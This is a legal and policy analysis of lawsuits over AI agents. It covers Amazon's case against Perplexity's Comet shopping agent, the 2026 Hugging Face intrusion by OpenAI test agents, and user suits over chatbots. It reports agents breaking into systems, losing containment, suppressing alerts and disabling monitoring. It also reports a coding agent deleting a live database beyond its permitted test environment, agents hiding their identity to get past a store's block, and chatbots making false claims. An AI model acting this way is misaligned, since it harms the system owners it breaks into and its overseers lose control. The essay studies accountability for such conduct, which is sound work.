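Comet's agent, which the courts call the Assistant, can find and buy products on Amazon from inside the user's account. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon asked Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store about a year before it sued, and Perplexity agreed but resumed sending them when it released Comet. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, which software normally does with a user-agent string, a short text sent with each request to a website. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

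Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around the barrier. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent a cease-and-desist letter and sued on 4 November.

Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's equivalent hacking law, which a plaintiff has since used against OpenAI. Its main accusation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), was that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. A CFAA plaintiff must show at least $5,000 in losses within a year but doesn't have to show that any shopper was worse off.

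On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. She thought the question was close, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but concluded that a customer's permission was not enough once Amazon had refused to give its own. She relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 decision against a company that kept using Facebook with users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop.

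The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it on the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). On 4 August, three of its judges lifted the injunction. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September.

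### Why the judges decided that the user had accessed Amazon

The decision depended on which computer contacted Amazon. Wilson Sonsini's summary of the ruling describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product.
2. The browser on the user's computer loads a page from Amazon.
3. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction for what to do on the page.
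5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers helped direct the purchase but never communicated with Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" as a person or company, which excluded the Assistant, and "access" as entering a computer, which Perplexity had not done on the evidence before them. They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had gained access, so they did not have to decide whether Amazon's refusal made that access unauthorised.

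The judges distinguished Power Ventures because that company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The earlier court had also simply assumed there was access, as Zefang Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary on the case. California's law defines access more broadly, but the judges reached the same result because it still depends on who gains access or causes it.

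The judges were also cautious because the CFAA carries criminal penalties. If Perplexity had broken the law by shopping on Amazon, prosecutors might have been able to charge its users with helping. Courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise people for using a browser to shop.

Wu thinks the location of the connection is a poor basis for the rule, because many agents now run on the provider's computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. If two agents bought the same kettle on the same instructions, only one of their operators might be liable. Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. An operator can follow this advice without making its agent any safer or more honest, so the ruling gives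 operators little reason to change how their agents behave.

The judges limited the decision to access under these two statutes and to the facts in the record. They left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself gain access, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. They decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, so they sent the case back to the lower court. In a footnote, they preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service.

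### Contract claims and technical blocks

A platform can win on a contract claim even when its hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles did not break the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray notes that the case ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

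Amazon has a harder case if only its customers agreed to its terms. It would have to either show that Perplexity wrongfully induced those customers to break the terms or sue the customers. Wu notes that the terms let Amazon close the accounts of people who use unauthorised agents, but that nothing in the record suggests it has closed any Comet users' accounts. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* warns that a platform could send its users threatening letters. Such enforcement would target the shoppers whom oversight of agents is supposed to protect.

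On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal if the statement concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, because the judges said that different facts might change the result. The filing also illustrates an advantage of wealthy plaintiffs, since few shoppers could keep investigating a company's servers after losing an appeal.

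The previous evening, Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's terms. Amazon needed no court order to do this, while more than ten months of litigation against Perplexity had not produced an injunction that took effect. But if Perplexity did get around the 2025 barrier within a day, a technical block may not last long without the threat of legal action.

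### Security concerns or suppression of a competitor

Amazon has a reasonable security argument. An agent in a customer's account can see addresses and past orders and spend money, and Brave's test showed that a stranger could hijack one. If agents don't identify themselves, Amazon may struggle to tell a customer's agent from a thief's software. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse uses these details from secure storage without being able to see them.

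However, the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges found the cybersecurity concerns about Comet unconvincing. They were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, a concern close to the kettle case. Amazon had the money and motive to show that a rival's agent served shoppers badly, yet its evidence was weak and abstract. Comet may not have been steering anyone. Even if it had been, Amazon could see only what the agent did in its store, not what the user had asked for or what Perplexity's servers had told the agent to do.

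Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with adverts (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and adverts are worth less if an agent looks at the page instead of a person. In May 2026 it announced Alexa for Shopping, which answers questions typed into its search bar (Bloomberg Law (2026), *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*). It has also blocked web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, among others (Modern Retail (2025)).

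Amazon's complaints about Muse also go beyond security. It objects that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages, which even a perfectly secure agent would do. Wu points out that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' websites.

Both motives are probably real. But the ban Amazon sought went further than its security concerns required, since a narrower order could have required Comet to identify itself and meet a security standard while still letting it shop. The Ninth Circuit also weighed the effect on shoppers. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

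The dispute also shows a weakness in proposals for agent identifiers, because an operator has little reason to identify its agent if stores will then block it. A law requiring identification would work better if it also limited the grounds on which a large platform could refuse an agent.

In McAfee and colleagues' model, accurate courts discourage competitors from suing over conduct that benefits consumers. In the Comet case, two courts disagreed about a new technology, and the first court's ruling would have kept Comet off Amazon for months. Relying on courts to filter out such suits is therefore risky, particularly when the smaller company may run out of money before an appeal.

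Wu proposes a test that would bring the store's interest closer to the shopper's. Courts would presume that an operator has the user's permission to enter a site, unless it uses the visit for its own ends. A store could then win by showing that an agent had stopped working for its user. An agent that chooses a $60 kettle for the commission has arguably done so, although the operator would reply that the user wanted a kettle and got one. Wu acknowledges that the store never sees the user's instruction. It would have to start from its own server records and get the rest of the evidence through discovery.

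### Competitors and data protection in Europe

The EU Court of Justice confirmed in October 2024 that a competitor may be able to sue over how a company handles its customers' data (Lindenapotheke, C-21/23). A German pharmacist had sold medicines through Amazon's marketplace without asking customers for explicit consent to process their health data. A rival pharmacist sued under Germany's unfair competition law, which already relies heavily on private plaintiffs.

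The defendant argued that only the people whose data was involved, data protection authorities and certain associations could enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Court disagreed, holding that the regulation allows national laws that let competitors sue over GDPR violations as unfair commercial practices. It reasoned that such suits add to the other remedies and can prevent many violations. It also held that the customers' order details were health data even when the medicine needed no prescription. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for the rival pharmacist in March 2025.

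The decision permits such suits but does not require member states to allow them. Where national law allows them, competitors could help notice violations by AI agents and trace them to an operator. A rival shopping service can read the kettle agent's privacy notice and sign up to see whether the agent asks for consent. If the operator needs consent to use purchase histories and never asks for it, a few screenshots may be enough to start a case.

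The rival would need the operator's records to prove a violation if the operator had consent to use the histories for "better recommendations" and then used them to find people who don't compare prices. Those records would be hard to get, because German courts have no equivalent of the broad US discovery process. A data protection authority can demand them directly. Competitor suits are therefore most useful against missing consents and other visible violations. If competitors pursued those, the authority would have more time for hidden ones.

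### False statements about and by AI products

Advertising is also easy for a competitor to check. In 2023 the law firm MillerKing sued DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", for false advertising under the Lanham Act. MillerKing argued that the company was offering legal services without a licence. A federal court in Illinois dismissed the case that November, ruling that the firm lacked standing (a sufficient stake to sue) because it had not shown any injury, such as a lost client.

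Unlike MillerKing, the FTC did not need to show that it had lost a client. In September 2024 it accused DoNotPay of never testing whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. MillerKing had complained about the advertising 18 months before the FTC announced its case, but only the FTC obtained a remedy. A large competitor with sales data might have been able to prove an injury, but this is difficult in a market with many sellers because a misled customer could have come from any of them.

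Competitors can also become defendants when they test a rival's product. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued its rival Doximity in June 2025, alleging that Doximity's executives had posed as doctors to extract secrets from the tool. Doximity filed counterclaims, including one for false advertising. Courts will have to distinguish legitimate testing from theft of trade secrets, since both can involve a false account and a long list of questions.

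German plaintiffs have gone to court over statements made by AI systems. In 2025 a doctors' association asked a Frankfurt court for an urgent order against Google, arguing that Google's AI search summary misdescribed an operation and drew patients away from doctors' websites. The court accepted that a false summary could break competition law but found that this one was not false when read as a whole. In Hamburg the same year, the campaign group Campact won an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, falsely claimed on X that taxpayers funded the group.

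Both plaintiffs could read the statement they objected to, but a store may find it harder to sue over a shopping agent's recommendations. Under the Lanham Act, the false statement must be part of commercial advertising or promotion, and courts usually require it to have reached a substantial part of the market. It is unclear how courts would apply these requirements to a million private answers, each written for one user. Leaving a product out may not be a false statement unless the agent claimed, for example, to have found the cheapest kettle.

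### Misconduct that competitors pursue and ignore

A competitor has the strongest reason to sue when it loses customers to misconduct, can see the evidence, and doesn't do the same thing itself.

| Misconduct | Reason for a competitor to sue | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about an agent's accuracy | It loses customers to the false claims | The other side may challenge its own claims |
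| False statements about a competitor's product | It loses sales or reputation | Answers vary, so the statement may be hard to reproduce |
| Leaving out a store's cheaper product | The store loses sales | The store can't see why the agent left it out |
| Entering a store's website against its wishes | The store loses advertising income and control | The store may run similar agents |
| Using customer data unlawfully | Companies that obey the law have higher costs | It may use data in the same way |
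| Letting commissions bias recommendations | Commissions pay for a cheaper service than it can offer | It may take commissions too |
| Buying the wrong product | Almost none | Unhappy users may switch to it |

Overcharging is a particular problem because it can help a rival. If one shopping agent steers people to expensive products, a competing agent looks better by comparison or can start steering too. The US Supreme Court described a similar effect in the antitrust case Matsushita v. Zenith (1986), explaining that companies can't recover damages for a conspiracy among their rivals to raise prices, because they stand to gain from it. In the kettle case, the store that loses the sale has a reason to sue, but a rival agent may not.

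Companies are least likely to sue competitors over practices that the whole industry shares. A company that takes hidden commissions and sues a rival for doing the same invites a countersuit, and a win would outlaw part of its own income. Rival grocery platforms had the expertise to discover Instacart's price tests, but nonprofit groups exposed them. A new company that takes no commissions would have more reason to sue, though it might not be able to afford it.

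Competitors can also settle on terms that benefit both of them but harm users. Amazon might let an agent into its store if the agent shows Amazon's adverts or ranks Amazon's products higher. Such a deal would end the dispute over access, and neither company would then have a reason to tell a court that the agent was steering its users.

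## Nonprofit and government lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself and soon learned who was responsible, so it was in a much better position to sue than a store that can't see why an agent passed over its product. It had not sued by the end of September. A nonprofit sued instead, and California's attorney general followed seven weeks later in the same court. Because both sued the same company over the same events, their cases allow a fairly direct comparison of private and public enforcement.

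When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role, it explained that it had been measuring how well its models could hack and had turned off some of the safeguards its products use. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. No customer gave the agents instructions or kept a record of what they did. The lawsuits are therefore mainly about how a developer tests its models, and are only indirect evidence of how well anyone could oversee agents that the public uses.

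### Who noticed the intrusion, and who acted on it

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked the intrusion to its own tests. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and OpenAI's investigators made the connection the next day, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July.

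Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agent. Tracing it could have taken far longer if OpenAI had kept quiet. The signed identifiers that some companies have introduced for shopping agents would probably not have helped, because an agent that breaks in with stolen passwords is unlikely to attach its operator's name.

In late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internet when it was not supposed to have access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what the team's observation meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. Outsiders could hardly have learned of them in time unless an employee had come forward.

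| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |
| August | State attorneys general write to OpenAI; California opens a formal investigation; Alabama issues a subpoena |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings; the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| 28 September | Florida asks a court for an injunction against OpenAI |
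| 29 September | The nonprofit LASST sues OpenAI |
| End of September | California serves a subpoena; the FTC confirms an investigation |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits sue five AI companies |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Public authorities were the first to demand answers. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) joined the states' letter in August and announced its subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 24 August. California's formal investigation also dates from August, a month before any nonprofit sued (California Department of Justice, 2026).

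The FTC's investigation concerns possible harm to consumers and covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models would not apply to the stage at which these agents escaped.

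LASST, a private group, was the first to sue over the intrusion itself. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC described the case as apparently the first public one to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. Florida had gone to court a day earlier, but it added its request to a case it had brought in June, before the intrusion.

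LASST's seven-week lead over California is weak evidence that private enforcers are faster. LASST took most of its facts from the August reports and sued 34 days after they appeared, while California was still trying to obtain facts that OpenAI had not published. A plaintiff that relies on public information can usually file sooner. LASST's lawsuit did not prompt California's investigation, which had already started. LASST may still have helped, because its staff briefed regulators about the incident before it sued.

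### LASST's legal theory

LASST, or Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, is based in New York and brought the case with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives a detailed account of the complaint. LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone or something else to access it, without permission. That act lets the owner of a computer sue over a loss, but LASST didn't own any of the computers that the agents entered. It therefore used the UCL, as follows:

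1. OpenAI, through its agents, knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, took data and introduced harmful code. The computer-access act forbids all three.
2. Breaking that act makes the conduct an "unlawful" business practice under the UCL. LASST also calls OpenAI's conduct "unfair" because it leaves other people to bear the cost of unsafe decisions.
3. OpenAI cannot defend itself by blaming the agents.
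4. LASST lost staff time because of the incident, which gives it standing to sue under the UCL.

The third step depends on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible as both the developer and the deployer of these agents.

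The section removes one defence, but LASST must still prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI could reply that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing, which is different from arguing that the agents acted on their own. The dates help OpenAI, since its alert came about a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST's main evidence is OpenAI's decision to disable its hacking safeguards and give the agents tasks they couldn't solve in the intended way. But willful blindness is more than carelessness. It normally means that someone suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. The case could therefore depend on what OpenAI's staff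 understood in late May.

Another difficulty is that section 1714.46 refers to harm to the plaintiff. The agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, whereas LASST's loss is time its staff chose to spend afterwards. OpenAI could argue that the section does not cover such a loss, although LASST would reply that the incident caused it.

LASST does have one advantage that Amazon lacks in its case against Perplexity. OpenAI's agents entered the computers without going through a customer's browser, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that somebody else had gained access.

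### Standing based on diverted staff time

Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property. LASST says it diverted dozens of staff hours from its other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the intrusion. It had given three briefings by the time it sued.

The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023). The association, which represents doctors, had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on out-of-network referrals. The court held that an organisation can have standing if it spends resources responding to a threat to its existing mission, as long as it would have spent them even if it were not planning to sue, which excludes time spent preparing a lawsuit.

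OpenAI can contest both conditions. Explaining the legal risks of unsafe technology seems close to LASST's ordinary work, so a court might doubt that the briefings diverted its staff from other work. Some of the hours may also have gone into researching the lawsuit. And the doctors' association could show that the insurer's policy affected its members, while LASST relies on its own lost time.

LASST sued in San Francisco Superior Court, where California's rule on this kind of standing is more generous than the federal one. In FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to gather information and campaign against what the defendant did.

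If LASST's standing holds up, a very small loss will be enough for it to seek an order that changes how a leading AI developer tests its models. If its staff spent 50 hours on the briefings at $100 an hour, for example, the loss would be $5,000. Nobody would bring a complex lawsuit to recover that amount, and LASST isn't asking for the money. Allowing such suits would partly solve the problem Shavell described, in which plaintiffs don't sue because most of the benefit would go to other people. It would also let almost any advocacy group that works on AI sue over almost any well-publicised incident, provided it had spent some time responding before it thought of suing.

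Public authorities don't need an argument like this. In its June complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office said it had investigated the matter and decided that enforcement served the public interest. California's attorney general also doesn't have to show a loss to sue under the UCL. The state can therefore focus on whether OpenAI broke the law, while LASST may spend much of its effort establishing that it has standing to sue.

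### Why Hugging Face did not sue

In theory, private enforcement works best when a victim knows who caused the harm. Hugging Face knew, and it also had its own server records, a clear right to sue under the computer-access act and three years to do so. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was taking no action. He attributed this to "structural reasons".

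The companies' public statements suggest what some of those reasons might be. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the intrusion together, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a restricted programme that lets security teams use OpenAI's models for defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for the collaboration and said no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Hugging Face also depends on AI developers to publish their models on its platform, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them. A lawsuit would also have let OpenAI demand records of Hugging Face's security weaknesses.

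Cooperation may well have been better for Hugging Face than a lawsuit, because it got information about the attack quickly and help repairing its systems. But cooperation does much less for the next company that an agent breaks into. In the two best-known disputes over agents entering someone else's systems, Amazon sued a company whose agents threatened its business, while Hugging Face worked with a company that had done it more obvious harm. These are only two cases, but businesses seem to decide whether to sue an AI company partly based on whether they want to keep working with it.

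When the victim of an intrusion does not sue, an advocacy group or a public authority may. The advocacy group LASST and the state of California have both sued over the Hugging Face intrusion. Neither needed Hugging Face's consent, although its records and witnesses would make their cases easier to prove.

### Published reports and subpoenas

LASST had no power to demand documents before it sued, so it took much of its account from the two reports of 26 August, which contained details that a plaintiff would normally need discovery to obtain. LASST could describe which safeguards OpenAI had left off, allege that about 700 agents took part, and quote some of the agents' reasoning during the attack. OpenAI had announced both reports by 29 July, before the attorneys general sent their letter, so legal pressure from the states was probably not the reason it published them.

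But a plaintiff that relies on a company's publications learns mostly what the company was willing to publish. METR and Redwood Research studied how the models behaved, and OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That period excludes the May warnings, which bear most directly on what OpenAI knew. Companies may also disclose less if a frank report is likely to be used in a complaint a month later. A legal duty to publish such reports would reduce this problem, because companies could not lawfully withhold them.

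The four nonprofits that sued on 12 November (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) also relied on public sources. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites newspapers and broadcasters for further incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. News coverage was enough to show that the problem went beyond one company, since Anthropic's model was responsible for the false tip. It is less likely to show what each company knew beforehand or which precautions would have worked.

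California could issue subpoenas before it sued, so it should have had much better evidence, but by its own account the subpoenas produced very little. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding the full list of incidents it knows about. If these allegations are accurate, about three months of investigation had given California little more than the publicly available information LASST could read.

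OpenAI disputes this account. In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an Associated Press report, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep sharing information. He pointed to the published reports and to stronger safeguards, and objected that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He acknowledged that the intrusion was serious but called LASST's lawsuit "completely without merit".

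California's complaint also draws on OpenAI's publications. The state cites OpenAI's early October report that agents the company used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. So even a public authority with subpoenas relied partly on what OpenAI had chosen to disclose.

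The state still has an advantage over LASST because it can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, whereas LASST may lose its case over standing before it gets many documents through discovery. However, the dispute suggests that the power to demand records is much less useful when a company responds slowly or selectively and the authority has to go to court for the rest. The kettle agent's operator could delay an investigation in the same way, with far less public attention than OpenAI had.

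### Injunctions, civil penalties and profits

LASST wants an injunction that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents it develops or uses. It also asks for its legal fees, but no damages. Whitmer told Axios that the aim was to make OpenAI and the rest of the industry change how they develop AI, so that this doesn't happen again.

The proposed order might not achieve that. OpenAI already has a legal duty not to break into other people's computers, so an injunction would mainly add the threat of punishment for contempt of court. And because the order would cover only knowing access, if OpenAI's agents broke in somewhere without anyone at the company realising, OpenAI could argue that it had not violated the order. An order to keep test agents off the internet, or to have staff watch for escapes, would be easier to enforce. But LASST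 would need to know a lot about OpenAI's testing to draft such an order well, and a judge would need expert help to supervise it.

Florida asked for something much broader, an order blocking OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The four nonprofits also want an injunction and have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX alongside OpenAI, arguing that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. LASST's founder and Gerstein Harrow are among the nonprofits' lawyers. Because the two nonprofit cases depend on a small, overlapping group of lawyers, they are not independent evidence that private groups will step in.

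The four nonprofits have a good reason to ask for an injunction instead of damages. They cite a November securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, no company could pay for the worst outcomes, and in that situation Shavell's theory favours preventing the harm in advance. But this doesn't show that a court should write safety rules for five companies, and a judge may well decide that legislators or regulators should do it.

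California wants changes to OpenAI's practices as well as money. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state argues that OpenAI's inadequate safeguards broke consumer protection law and created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. It also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety. These claims depend less than LASST's on proving that anyone at OpenAI knew about this particular intrusion, because the state argues that the attack was foreseeable from the way OpenAI ran its tests.

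Civil penalties under the UCL, which only public authorities can seek, are at most $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million users who saw a misleading statement about safety, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The state's claims about deceptive promises could therefore matter far more for deterrence than its claims about the break-ins that prompted the case.

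California also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the challenged practices, which goes beyond the restitution that private plaintiffs can get. But the agents earned nothing by breaking into Hugging Face, and OpenAI found that the attack did not improve their test scores. OpenAI gained whatever time and money it saved by testing without better safeguards. This gain is the b in the deterrence condition, and a court would find it very hard to estimate.

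OpenAI also began to change its practices before anyone sued over the intrusion. By 26 August it had locked away the research prototype and delayed some training runs, and it was tightening the isolation of its test systems and spending more on monitoring its agents. If its agents break into fewer systems in future, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the lawsuits rather than the embarrassment of July, the investigations or OpenAI's own interest in controlling its models.

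An injunction would still be useful because, unlike OpenAI's voluntary changes, it would bind the company even if it later decided that the new safeguards were slowing it down. LASST would again depend on published reports, victims or employees to learn that OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards, unless the court ordered OpenAI to report regularly or let an outside expert inspect its tests. California could issue new subpoenas, but it would need the staff to read the answers and the persistence to go back to court if they were incomplete.

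## Lawsuits by users and the evidence they can obtain

Users injured by an AI system can sue over their own losses, so they don't need LASST's argument about diverted staff time. Some also have a record of what the system told them. So far, the best-known suits concern chatbots or decision software rather than AI agents. They are good evidence of how courts treat users' claims, but weaker evidence of how often users could catch an agent misbehaving.

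| Case | System | What the plaintiff noticed | Result or latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Website chatbot | Staff contradicted the chatbot | Tribunal ordered C$812 in February 2024 |
| Mobley v. Workday | Hiring software | Over 100 rejections | Hearing on group claims due in March 2027 |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Companion chatbot | Conversations her son had before his death | Parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
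| Raine v. OpenAI and later suits | General chatbot | Conversations before a death or other injury | Courts have combined many of the later suits |
| Emma v. Google | Chatbot on a school laptop | An alert about a document | Google moved the case to federal court |
| Lim v. OpenAI | Chatbot website | Tracking code | Filed in May 2026 |

### What users have sued over

In the simplest case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Airline staff later said this was wrong. Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal without a lawyer, using a screenshot of the reply as evidence. The tribunal fees were C$125.

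In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal called "a remarkable submission". Air Canada offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. A low-cost tribunal can therefore handle a small, visible loss well. But the order compensated only one passenger, and C$812 is too little to deter an airline. Air Canada had already told Moffatt, a year before the decision, that it had noted the error so it could update the chatbot.

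In a much larger case, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which employers use to sort job applications, discriminates by age, race and disability. HR Dive reported that he and other applicants noticed that many rejections came quickly, some at hours when people were unlikely to be working. The timing suggests that software rejected them, but not that it did so because of their age.

In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that in June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. Workday has asked her to break up the age group and to refuse broader classes that could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), she will hear both requests on 9 March 2027,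 four years after Mobley sued.

Mobley's suit also kept a claim in court after federal policy turned against it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, supported him early in the case. In April 2025 the president ordered the agency to stop enforcing the law against practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, which is Mobley's main theory (Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). The order did not bind private plaintiffs, but their resources are limited. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that in January 2026 his lawyers were defending themselves against the judge's criticism of their delays and looking for other firms to help.

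The suits over deaths involve far greater harm. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot app Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, after finding his conversations with ChatGPT. Other families also sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones.

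Private plaintiffs acted before public authorities did. The FTC sent formal questions to seven chatbot companies in September 2025, almost a year after Garcia sued. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, so they can concentrate on what it told the public, whereas a family seeking damages has to prove what caused a particular death.

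The companies changed their products before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations that November. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, because press coverage and the FTC's questions came at about the same time.

The consumer class actions of 2026 are mostly about conduct that users or technicians can see. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) describes Saje Lim's allegation that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent users' questions to Meta and Google. Anyone with the right skills can inspect what a web page sends. In Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, two subscribers allege that Perplexity reduced their service midway through the term they had paid for. Neither suit alleges that a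 system secretly favoured some products over others.

### The PocketOS deletion

The clearest recent example of harm by an agent became public without a court case. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was supposed to be working in a test environment but used an access token with broad permissions to delete the database and its backups.

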